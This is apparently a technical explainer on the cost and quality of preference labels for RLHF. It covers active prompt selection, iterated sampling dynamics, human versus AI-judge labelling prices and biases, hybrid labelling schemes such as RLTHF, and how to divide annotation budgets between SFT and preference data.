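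- A second theorem, on statistical precision, assumes that the model can represent the true reward exactly and that the number of labels grows without limit. Its bound on lost reward is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of labels, which is no use for a model with billions of parameters and 161,000 prompts.
- The theorems cover an exact version of the method that nobody can run on a large model. The practical version replaces two constants with 1 and approximates whole-response probabilities token by token.

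The experiments are more persuasive than the guarantee. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels from a reward model instead of human labellers. In the second round of DPO, their method matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and so about 40% fewer labels. It finished with a KL divergence of 25.0 from the reference policy, compared with 35.2 for ordinary sampling. Each pair took three units of generation instead of two, so using 40% fewer pairs reduced total generation by only about 10%. When the researchers collected new labels at every training step, the method's final reward was almost the same as with ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), and the main benefit was a lower divergence.

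### Choosing the prompts

All the methods so far take the prompts as given. An earlier method, from Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, selects prompts as well. It describes each response y to a prompt x by a list of numerical features φ(x, y) and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty about a pair is

b = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)

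The matrix H adds up the information from all earlier labels, plus a small constant. Suppose the features are rhyme and humour, the constant is 1, and the team has already labelled 96 near-ties that differ by one unit of rhyme. Each label contributes 0.25, so H is 25 for rhyme and still 1 for humour. A new pair that differs by one unit has an uncertainty of 0.2 if the difference is in rhyme and 1 if it is in humour. The method finds the most uncertain pair for each prompt, then labels the most uncertain of those pairs.

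Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. In their example, 9,999 of 10,000 prompts might teach the same lesson while one requires a different one. If a team labels 100 prompts chosen at random, there is at least a 98% chance that it learns nothing about the unusual prompt and gets it wrong. This counts as failure because the theorem is about the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss would be less than 0.001 points of reward. The result therefore applies more to a team that must avoid even one bad answer, such as one training a medical assistant, than to a team that cares about average quality.

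With active selection, the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving the loss takes four times as many labels. The main proof assumes Bradley-Terry labels and fixed, known features. A real reward model's features change during training, so formulas like the one for b are only local approximations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks. Das and colleagues reported improvements over choosing prompts at random with GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, both very small by current standards.

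### When each round shapes the next

A team that repeatedly labels its policy's responses and retrains on them also changes which responses it will see in the next round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out where this loop leads. They mainly analyse IPO, short for identity preference optimization, which uses win rates directly instead of Bradley-Terry rewards. One round of training gives

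π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(η × W(y))

where W(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution, and η sets the strength of the update. It corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formulas.

If labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, some training objectives have the same solution whichever responses the team samples, but IPO's solution depends on the sampling. Suppose labellers prefer poem X to poem Y 60% of the time, and prefer either one to poem Z 95% of the time. If 80% of sampled responses are Z and the rest are split evenly between X and Y, the average win rates of X and Y against the sampled responses differ by only 2 points. If only 20% are Z, they differ by 8 points, and training favours X over Y more strongly. Sampling more good responses therefore trains the policy to distinguish between them better, but it also concentrates the policy on fewer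 of them.

Over many rounds, two more settings become important. One is λ, the share of sampling that is on-policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The other is α, which controls how closely the reference policy follows the current policy, from 0 if the reference never changes to 1 if the latest policy replaces it every round.

Trouble can start when preferences run in a circle. Readers might prefer poem 1 to poem 2 for its rhymes, 2 to 3 for its humour, and 3 to 1 for following the rule. If each wins with probability 1/2 + a, the policy keeps cycling between the poems whenever

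α² + (a × η × λ)² / 3 > 1

With a = 0.2, η = 10, α = 0.5 and fully on-policy sampling, the left side is 1.58 and the policy never settles. Taking half of the responses from a fixed source lowers the left side to 0.58. If the reference policy follows the current policy completely, reducing η or λ can't prevent the cycling in this example unless one of them is set to zero.

When preferences have a clear order, the danger is collapse onto one response. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens if α = 1. For smaller values, the top response's eventual share is at least

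1 − 1 / (exp(ηλδ / (2(1 − α))) − 1)

where δ depends on how far apart neighbouring responses are in their win rates against the fixed source. If η = 10, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees the top response at least 91% of the probability at α = 0.95. At α = 0.5 the result is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. It also gives no guarantee for fully on-policy sampling with α below 1, because δ is then zero.

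A collapsed policy writes the same poem for every user who asks for one about a goldfish. It also leaves the team little to label, because two samples from the same prompt will usually be identical.

These theorems consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and assume that the team knows every win rate exactly and trains to the optimum in each round. Chen and colleagues simulated the formulas on sets of four responses from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, without training a language model. They produced 118 sets with circular preferences and 4,924 with a clear order, but the circles arose partly because they picked a random criterion, such as helpfulness, for each comparison. The simulations ran for 3,000 rounds, far more than the 14 stages of Llama 2's data collection.

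## What does a label cost, and can an AI judge supply it?

A comparison costs roughly a dollar from a crowdworker, between $4 and $32 from a lawyer, and a cent or two from an AI judge, even when the judge votes 32 times on the same pair. On everyday prompts, an AI judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. But its errors follow a pattern, so buying more of its labels doesn't remove them, and several mixed schemes use people to correct or guide the judge.

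### How teams buy human labels

Most teams buy labels from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. Lambert writes that vendors have more customers than they can serve and favour large budgets and well-known names, so a new team may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract repeat business. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions. Teams have to book annotators for maths or coding weeks ahead.

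During the first weeks of a six-week contract, the two sides calibrate. The team checks whether the labels match what it wanted, narrows its goals, and discards a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. It hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert calls this a smaller contract and puts its price at about $500,000. If all six batches cost the same and the team discards half of the first two, it pays for six batches and keeps five, so each usable label costs 20% more than the invoiced price per label.

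Buying labels from a vendor can also cause problems beyond the price. A team whose model isn't ready can't easily postpone delivery, and may have to collect labels on responses from a model it doesn't trust. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data openly.

### What one comparison costs

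Published prices are mostly estimates. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use $1.30 as the price of one comparison by a crowdworker. They divided the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by the number of samples it produced. That project was red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful responses, so the work differed from choosing between two ordinary answers. The figure covers only labour, not the vendor's management and quality control.

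Their price for AI labels is based on public rates from July 2026 for running Qwen3-32B, an open model. It voted 32 times on each pair and wrote nearly 400 tokens per vote on chat responses. A single vote costs between 0.03 and 0.06 cents. Judging made up about 99% of the cost of the data, because a small model wrote the prompts and both responses for about 0.01 cents per pair.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared AI-written legal work, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The researchers valued the time of lawyers at partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through Snorkel AI, a data vendor, at $125. Both rates are assumptions, since many of the lawyers worked for free. Snorkel AI also supported the study and has an interest in the market for expert labels. The median doesn't reflect how long the slow cases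 took. Averaged over all the comparisons and the slower checklist scores, the time spent on each judgement was valued at nearly $16.

| Labeller and task | Price per label | Date of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworker, comparing two responses | $1.30 | 2026, from a 2022 project |
| Lawyer at $125 an hour, comparing legal work | $4.00 | 2026 |
| Lawyer at $1,000 an hour, comparing legal work | $32.00 | 2026 |
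| Qwen3-32B, 32 votes on two chat responses | $0.010 | July 2026 |
| Qwen3-32B, 32 votes on two summaries | $0.019 | July 2026 |
| AI judge, comparing two research proposals | $0.005 | December 2025 |
| Crowdworker, classifying one comment | $0.083 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.2, classifying one comment | $0.001 | April 2026 |

The proposal price comes from *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which gives $54.90 as the cost of one human proposal review. The last two rows come from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok. Deciding whether one short comment is hateful takes less reading than comparing two long answers, so those prices are a poor guide to what preference labels cost. People still cite an older figure of $0.67 per human comparison, which the blog post *The Economics of Alignment* takes from Lee and colleagues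 (2024).

By these figures, a crowdworker's comparison costs about 130 times as much as 32 AI votes on chat responses, and about 4,000 times as much as a single AI vote.

### How noise raises the price

A wrong label costs as much as a right one. Suppose each labeller picks the better goldfish poem 70% of the time, independently of the others. If three people label the same pair, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

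0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

The team pays three times as much to gain 8.4 points of accuracy, and further votes add less and less.

| Labels per pair | Majority is right | Cost at $1.30 a label | Cost per correctly labelled pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | $1.30 | $1.86 |
| 3 | 78.4% | $3.90 | $4.97 |
| 5 | 83.7% | $6.50 | $7.77 |
| 9 | 90.1% | $11.70 | $12.98 |

For training, a team can often do better by labelling more pairs than by labelling the same pairs repeatedly. Suppose it wants to learn whether readers prefer poems that rhyme, and it can afford nine labels. One label on each of nine pairs gives the right answer 90.1% of the time. Using three labels on each of three pairs, with a majority vote on each pair, gives it 88.0% of the time, because a majority vote treats a 2–1 split the same as a 3–0 one. New pairs cost little to generate, so repeated labels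 make most sense for test sets, where each label has to be right, and for checking the labellers themselves.

The table assumes that labellers make errors independently, which is optimistic. A confident opening line that misleads one labeller will probably mislead the next one too, so a majority vote helps less than the table suggests.

Discarding unreliable labellers also raises the price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers paid all of them but used only the answers of those they retained, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per 100. When all the crowdworkers' answers are counted, 100 correct answers cost $59.82 from crowdworkers and $85.13 from students, but those prices imply that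 the crowdworkers were right only about 69% of the time, compared with 81% for the students.

Experts also disagree. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2% of comparisons, although they generally saw different versions of the documents, which would lower agreement. Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team agreed with each other on 80% of 50 chat comparisons but only 60% of 50 summary comparisons. If both were equally accurate and their errors were independent, 60% agreement would mean each was right about 72% of the time.

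### What AI judges get wrong

Repeated votes remove only the random part of an AI judge's errors. The majority of 32 votes will almost always be right if each vote has an independent 70% chance of being right, but if the judge is consistently wrong about 30% of the pairs, all of those mistakes will remain. Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with its own majority on 91.9% of votes on chat responses, but such agreement doesn't show that the majority was right, since a judge that always chose the longer poem would reach 100%. As a rule of thumb, human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias, according to the summary of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data by his publisher, Manning.

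AI judges may favour whichever response comes first, but a team can easily correct for this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. Swapping the order doesn't correct for a bias towards style, because a response keeps its formatting in either position. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose between similar answers with and without markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bullet points. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The test used only 30 pairs, so the individual gaps are rough, but a policy trained on such labels would learn to add formatting that readers don't particularly want.

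AI judges also tend to favour longer answers and text from their own family of models. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used GPT models to label their training data, so they tested the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and told it to prefer concise answers. If they had tested with GPT-4, the trained model could have scored well by learning GPT's biases.

People are also biased towards longer documents. Yang and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Lawyers preferred the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker document to reverse which of the two was longer. Under the researchers' assumptions, about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the higher-level document was associated with length, though some of that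 may reflect sound judgement.

How well a judge replaces people depends on the task. Banerjee and colleagues checked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, against two team members who had labelled 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them on 72% and 76% of chat comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of summary comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other. With 50 comparisons, each rate has a standard error of about six percentage points. The team used gpt-oss-20b to score the trained models, but the training labels came from a different judge, Qwen3-32B, which this check did not cover.

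Agreement was weaker on legal work. Yang and colleagues ranked the three quality levels on each task, once from the lawyers' comparisons and once from GPT-5.4's. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.375, which is lower than the 0.5 that results from swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the lawyers, at 0.611, so a team can't assume that a stronger model will agree better with its experts.

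Lambert reports that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones in academic work, yet leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. AI judges score many of the academic benchmarks, which could make AI labels look better than they are.

### Sharing the work between people and AI judges

In the simplest mixed schemes, people label a small set and the AI judge uses it as guidance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its judges much the same guidelines as its human annotators, and up to eight labelled pairs from a trusted set. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), usually two or three people compared a pair of responses to each prompt, marked any leaked private information and explained their choice. The judge received these annotations whenever it scored new responses to the same prompt. The team pays for the human labels once and uses them throughout training, but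 only on the annotated prompts.

A second approach has people correct the AI's mistakes. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses a critic model to flag labels that look wrong. If the AI labels 80% of items correctly and the critic is perfect, people need to check only the remaining 20%. In practice, the critics missed some errors, which left the final models slightly worse. Checking an extra 10% nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets.

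Routing means deciding in advance whether a person or an AI should label each pair. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that learns how to make this choice. Combining the two sources can produce more accurate labels than either alone because people and AI judges make mistakes on different pairs. Suppose an AI judge is right on 90% of the easy pairs, which make up three-quarters of a dataset, and on 50% of the hard ones, while people are right on 75% of both. The AI alone would label 80% of the dataset correctly and people alone 75%, but sending the easy pairs to the AI and the hard ones to people would raise this to about 86%.

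| Who labels | Labels that are right | Average price per label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 75% | $1.30 |
| AI only | 80% | $0.01 |
| AI on easy pairs, people on hard pairs | 86% | $0.33 |

The gain depends on recognising the hard pairs before anyone labels them. If the router sent a random quarter of the pairs to people, accuracy would fall to 79% for the same price, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone. Routing also differs from choosing which pairs to label by uncertainty, because every pair gets a label and the router only decides whether a person or the AI provides it.

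### RLTHF and its baseline

Xu and colleagues' RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, finds the AI's mistakes with a reward model:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and a list of criteria.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, they take the reward model's score for GPT-4o's chosen response, subtract its score for the rejected one, and sort the pairs by the result.
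4. They trust the labels with large positive differences and reverse those with large negative ones. People start labelling at the edge of the reversed group, where GPT-4o's labels are most doubtful.
5. They train a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, repeating each human label four times, and return to step 3.

A reward model can disagree with some of its own training labels because it learns whatever pattern most of them share. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers goldfish poems that obey the rule but occasionally slips. The reward model learns the rule from the other pairs and scores the wrongly preferred poem below its rival, which exposes the error. But if GPT-4o always prefers longer poems, the reward model learns that too, and the wrong labels get large positive score differences, as correct ones do. The method is therefore much better at finding inconsistent errors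 than consistent ones. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted labels, under 0.1% of the data, which could reveal a gross misunderstanding but probably not a slight bias toward longer poems.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 labelled conversations, and on TL;DR, 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o was 74.7% accurate, and the reward model reached 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, GPT-4o was 78.8% accurate, and the reward model reached 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR.

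Human labels alone didn't produce these gains. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 87.7% after five rounds. It was 75.8% when the researchers used human labels but neither repeated them nor left out doubtful AI labels, and 75.7% when they used no human labels.

The baseline needs careful interpretation because its "human" labels came from existing datasets and Xu and colleagues cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They treated the cleaned labels as correct throughout. The table shows how often models trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the SFT model.

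| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The cleaning apparently removed real errors, since the cleaned labels gave better models. But it also made the labels treated as truth easier for a reward model to learn, which favours a method built on reward models. People in a real project would supply labels like those in the last row, which were hardly better than GPT-4o's. In RLTHF, the researchers also count each correction four times, so a wrong one does extra harm.

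The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that a few well-chosen corrections are enough if they are very reliable. At $1.30 per label, labelling 6% of HH-RLHF once would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for the whole dataset. If each correction needed nine votes to reach 90% accuracy, the cost would rise to about $113,000.

### Whether a label records a preference

Majority votes and cleaning assume that a labeller has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labellers often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small wording changes can alter their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator saw the model answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and rated it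 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two prompts with the same meaning.

These errors don't cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

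A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one. Consistency and severity could go together simply because someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes. The annotators scored single prompts, whereas most preference data consists of comparisons, which Ghafouri and colleagues concede can be a more direct task. They leave open whether filtering the annotators would improve a reward model.

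Ghafouri and colleagues answer several other objections. Errors that lean towards leniency will not average out, even over a large dataset. Giving each annotator separate parameters in the reward model would not solve the problem either, they argue, because one noise model can't distinguish random answers, which should be dropped, from answers that depend on the wording, which call for a better question. Carelessness doesn't explain all the inconsistencies, because some remained among people who passed attention checks. To limit the cost of their tests, they suggest repeating a small share of the items. Showing 2% of pairs twice would add 2% to the bill.

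Preference labels derived from people aren't reliably good. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit by treating a comment as better if it outscored an earlier one. The labels cost nothing, but models from all three families performed worse than their untrained baselines. Jokes and more visible comments also tend to score higher on Reddit, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

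### Learning more from each comparison

To learn how clear each preference was, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use signs of strength, such as how many annotators agreed or how quickly someone chose. Their method sorts a group of comparisons from the clearest to the closest and trains the reward model to reproduce the order. Let s be the reward of the winner minus the reward of the loser. For two comparisons, with the clearer one first, the probability of the observed order is

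e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary tie that has a difference of zero and always comes last. It pushes every s above zero, so winners score higher than losers. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose all four readers prefer the same poem in one pair of goldfish poems, and three of the four prefer the same poem in another pair. If the reward model gives the unanimous pair a score difference of 1.7 and the contested pair 0.5, the probability of ranking the unanimous pair's difference above the contested pair's, and both above zero, is 42%. Swapping the two differences lowers this probability to 17%, so training pushes the model to correct the order. The Bradley-Terry loss on the winners alone is the same in both cases, because the winners lead by the same two amounts.

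Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of response times within a group, and they compare times only within one annotator's work, because a slow reader's quick decision may take longer than a fast reader's hesitant one.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, the dataset from Miranda and colleagues' project, which has four human labels per comparison. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was clear or slight added 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Response time performed poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications, which hid how long the choice itself had taken. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't train a language policy with these reward models.

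The saving applies to teams that already collect several labels per pair. A team that buys one label per pair would need 2.8 times as many labels to use the method, even with 30% fewer pairs. Collecting 32 votes from an AI judge could supply a similar signal for a cent or two, but a unanimous vote from one model may only mean the pair triggers one of its biases.

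## Which method gives the most for a fixed budget?

The cheapest way to get a good response depends mainly on whether a program or a person checks the attempts. When a program checks them, sampling and revision can cost cents per good response, and hiring a human writer is worthwhile only where the policy almost never succeeds. When a person checks them, checking accounts for nearly the whole cost, so almost any amount of extra computing is worthwhile if it raises the success rate.

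### The cost of one good response

Let c be the cost of one attempt, including the check, and p the chance that the attempt meets the quality bar. A team needs 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per good response = c / p

The prices and success rates in this example are invented. A response costs $0.002, a critique $0.001, a revision $0.0025 and an automatic check $0.0005. One attempt at sampling consists of a response and a check, for $0.0025. One attempt at follow-up prompting consists of a draft, a critique, a revision and a check of the revision, for $0.006. If 2% of fresh samples and 10% of revisions are good, the costs are

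sampling: 0.0025 / 0.02 = $0.125

revision: 0.006 / 0.10 = $0.06

A budget of $1,000 therefore buys 8,000 good responses by sampling or about 16,700 by revision.

Revision is cheaper per good sample than fresh sampling when it multiplies the success rate by more than it multiplies the cost per attempt. Here it costs 2.4 times as much per attempt, so it has to raise the success rate from 2% to more than 4.8%. If more than about 42% of fresh samples are good, revision can't be cheaper at these prices, because it would need a success rate above 100%.

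A team can lower the break-even point by writing several revisions of the same draft. With eight revisions per draft and critique, each revision costs about $0.0034 including its check, and the success rate has to rise only 1.35-fold. Ye and Ng revised the best of several drafts and got better results than random sampling did with the same number of responses. But eight revisions of one draft may all keep the same fault.

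The comparison changes if a person checks each attempt for $1 instead of a program:

| Check | Sampling | Revision | Rise in success rate that revision needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program, $0.0005 | $0.125 | $0.06 | 2.4-fold |
| Person, $1 | $50.10 | $10.06 | 1.0035-fold |

With human checks, revision pays off if it raises the success rate from 2% to just 2.01%.

An unreliable automatic check can still save money if it comes before the human one. The judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. If it costs $0.0005 per response and a person checks only what it accepts, the cost per good response falls from $50.10 to $3.86 for sampling and from $10.06 to $1.57 for revision. The team loses a tenth of its good responses but avoids paying a person to read most of the bad ones.

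### When a writer is cheapest

Suppose an expert writes a good response every time for $30. Hiring the expert is cheaper than another method when that method's cost per good response, c / p, is above $30, which means p is below c / 30. With automatic checks, that threshold is a success rate of 0.008% for sampling and 0.02% for revision. With human checks, it is about 3.3% for both. At the success rates in the example, the expert is therefore cheaper than sampling with human checks, but revision with human checks is cheaper than either.

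In practice, a team doesn't know the success rate for a new prompt, and each failure makes a low rate more likely. Suppose a person checks every sample, half of the prompts have a success rate of 20%, and the other half have a rate of 0.01%. Another sample is worth buying only if its chance of success is above 3.3%. That chance is 3.5% after seven failures and 2.9% after eight, so the team should hire the writer after eight failures. This costs $23.60 per prompt on average, compared with $30 for using the writer every time. Sampling until something works would cost about $10,000 for each hard prompt.

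### What the formula leaves out

Dividing the cost per sample by the average success rate underestimates the cost of a good response when some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose half of the prompts have a success rate of 3.9% and the other half have one of 0.1%. With automatic checks, the 2% average gives an estimate of $0.125 per good response, but getting one for every prompt costs an average of $1.28 per prompt.

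The formula also assumes that the check is accurate. If the AI judge made the final decision, the team would pay under $0.04 per accepted sample, but only 27% of those samples would be good. With revision, two-thirds would be good.

The formula also doesn't account for lost diversity. A hundred revisions with the same structure count as much as a hundred different responses, although the policy will probably learn less from them. Fixed costs can also reverse a comparison. If writing and testing the revision prompts takes $500 of someone's time, the saving of $0.065 per good response covers that cost only after about 7,700 good responses.

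### SFT examples or preference pairs

A team can use a good response as an SFT example or as the chosen response in a preference pair. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how to divide one annotation budget between these two uses. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths. Budgets ran up to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% went to SFT and the rest to DPO pairs.

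With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew, giving a larger share to preference pairs usually worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT.

Spending the whole budget on preference pairs worked badly, especially in maths. The original model often answered with a single word or phrase, and DPO on 10,000 pairs taught it some step-by-step reasoning but not the required format. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved maths results by 15% to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO keeps the model too close to its original style. Lowering β, which loosens this constraint, helped slightly.

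These comparisons treat an SFT example and a preference pair as equally expensive. Annotation with GPT-4o in February 2025 cost the researchers $0.0023 per SFT example and $0.0011 per preference pair. For human annotation, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per SFT example and $0.67 per preference pair. They then simulated prices for an SFT example ranging from one-fifth to ten times the price of a preference pair. At most of these prices, preference pairs were the better purchase after some initial SFT. SFT was worth a larger share of the budget only when the budget was small or SFT examples were much cheaper than preference pairs.

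The ratio can fall well outside that range when experts write the responses. At $30 for a written response and $1.30 for a crowdworker's comparison, it is 23 to 1, which favours pairs even more. But the price of a comparison may not include finding a good response. If the chosen response has to meet a high standard, finding it by revision adds $0.06 in the example above, over 50 times the cost of GPT-4o's annotation.

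The exact split may not need much tuning. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, used the same four tasks, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples in most tests. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range from no SFT to all SFT scored within 10% of the best split. That share generally grew as they raised the price of an SFT example from one to ten times that of a preference pair.

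A 10% tolerance is generous, since a split that scores 72 counts as close to one that scores 80. Scores rise slowly with more data, so a small loss in score can waste much of a budget. If doubling the data adds two points, a split that scores four points lower wastes three-quarters of the money. A wide range of splits can therefore fall within the tolerance, even though Raghavendra and colleagues found that a good split needed only a quarter of the data to match a worse one.

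Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the split between SFT and preference data by testing five splits on the smallest model in a family, at the full budget, and taking the midpoint of the acceptable range. In their existing runs, the chosen split scored within 5% of the larger model's best in 94.3% of cases. But testing both extremes requires a full budget's worth of SFT examples and another of preference pairs, so a team starting with no data would have to spend twice its budget. The method is more practical for a team that already has suitable data, such as a public dataset for the same task.

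Wang and colleagues estimate that training costs $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example. That is over a thousand times less than human annotation, but sometimes a sizeable fraction of the $0.001 they assume for AI annotation. Each study trained and tested its models on the same kind of task, so their budget splits may not suit a general assistant.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A team can also spend its budget on two responses to each of many prompts, or on more responses to each of fewer prompts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, compared these options for training a reward model. They sampled N responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then paired the best response, as judged by an existing reward model, with either a random one or the worst one. The new reward model was as accurate when trained on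 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as on 8,192 pairs at N = 2.

| Design | Pairs | Responses generated | Comparisons needed to find every best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 2 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| N = 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 30,720 |

If picking the best response costs the same whatever N is, N = 16 saves 6,144 labels but requires 16,384 extra responses, so it is cheaper when one label costs more than about 2.7 responses. Pukdee and colleagues accordingly recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more pairs when labels are cheap.

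The last column shows a problem with this advice when people compare two responses at a time. A knockout tournament among N responses takes N − 1 comparisons, because every response except the winner has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues put it at about log₂ N, which is the number of rounds. With N = 16, there are four rounds but 15 comparisons. If people do the comparing, N = 16 would need nearly four times as many comparisons as N = 2. A large N saves labour only if a person can pick the winner at a glance, as with a set of images, or if a model picks it.

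The theory behind the advice applies to a simpler case, in which the rejected response is an independent draw from the policy. The difference that training aims for between the rewards of responses A and B is then

N × log[F(A) / F(B)] + a term that stays bounded as N grows

where F is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than the one in question. If F is 80% for one goldfish poem and 40% for another, the first term is 1.4 at N = 2 and 11.1 at N = 16. A larger difference makes it less likely that the reward model will put the two in the wrong order. But a large N also means that middling responses rarely win, so the data contains few comparisons among them. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback, the smaller N caught up but didn't overtake.

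More good responses don't always make a better reward model. When Pukdee and colleagues changed the mix of candidate responses in a safety dataset, adding low-scoring ones improved the reward model's accuracy and adding high-scoring ones clearly reduced it. They argue that a safety reward model has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, and that mediocre candidates help it do so.

For reinforcement learning, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a rule for splitting a computing budget. If every sampled response costs the same and prompts cost nothing extra, new prompts are a better use of the budget than more responses per prompt. If processing each prompt has its own cost, the best number of responses per prompt grows with

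(cost of processing a prompt / cost of writing a response)^(2/3)

If prompts become eight times as expensive relative to responses, the best number of responses per prompt only quadruples. This rule comes from a bound on estimation error, so it doesn't account for the value of finding a rare good response. If only 2% of responses succeed, a team may still need many responses per prompt.

Some prompts yield more useful preference data than others. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much the predicted preferences vary across pairs of sampled responses. DPO on human-labelled pairs from the top 10% of prompts scored 0.6 to 1.8 points higher on three measures than DPO on the full dataset. The ranking requires generating and scoring extra responses for every prompt, including those that won't be labelled. If this costs $0.02 per prompt and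 a label costs $1.30, ranking ten prompts and labelling one costs $1.50, compared with $13 for labelling all ten.

Test sets for reward models have a similar trade-off. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared test sets with equal numbers of simulated comparisons. Including more responses per prompt made a test set better at predicting best-of-N results, but the benefit faded quickly when the budget was limited. It did not significantly improve predictions of reinforcement learning results.

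### More labels or better ones

A large number of poor labels may add almost nothing. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set did not improve the reward model. With checked data, performance kept rising as the dataset grew. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 of the checked pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

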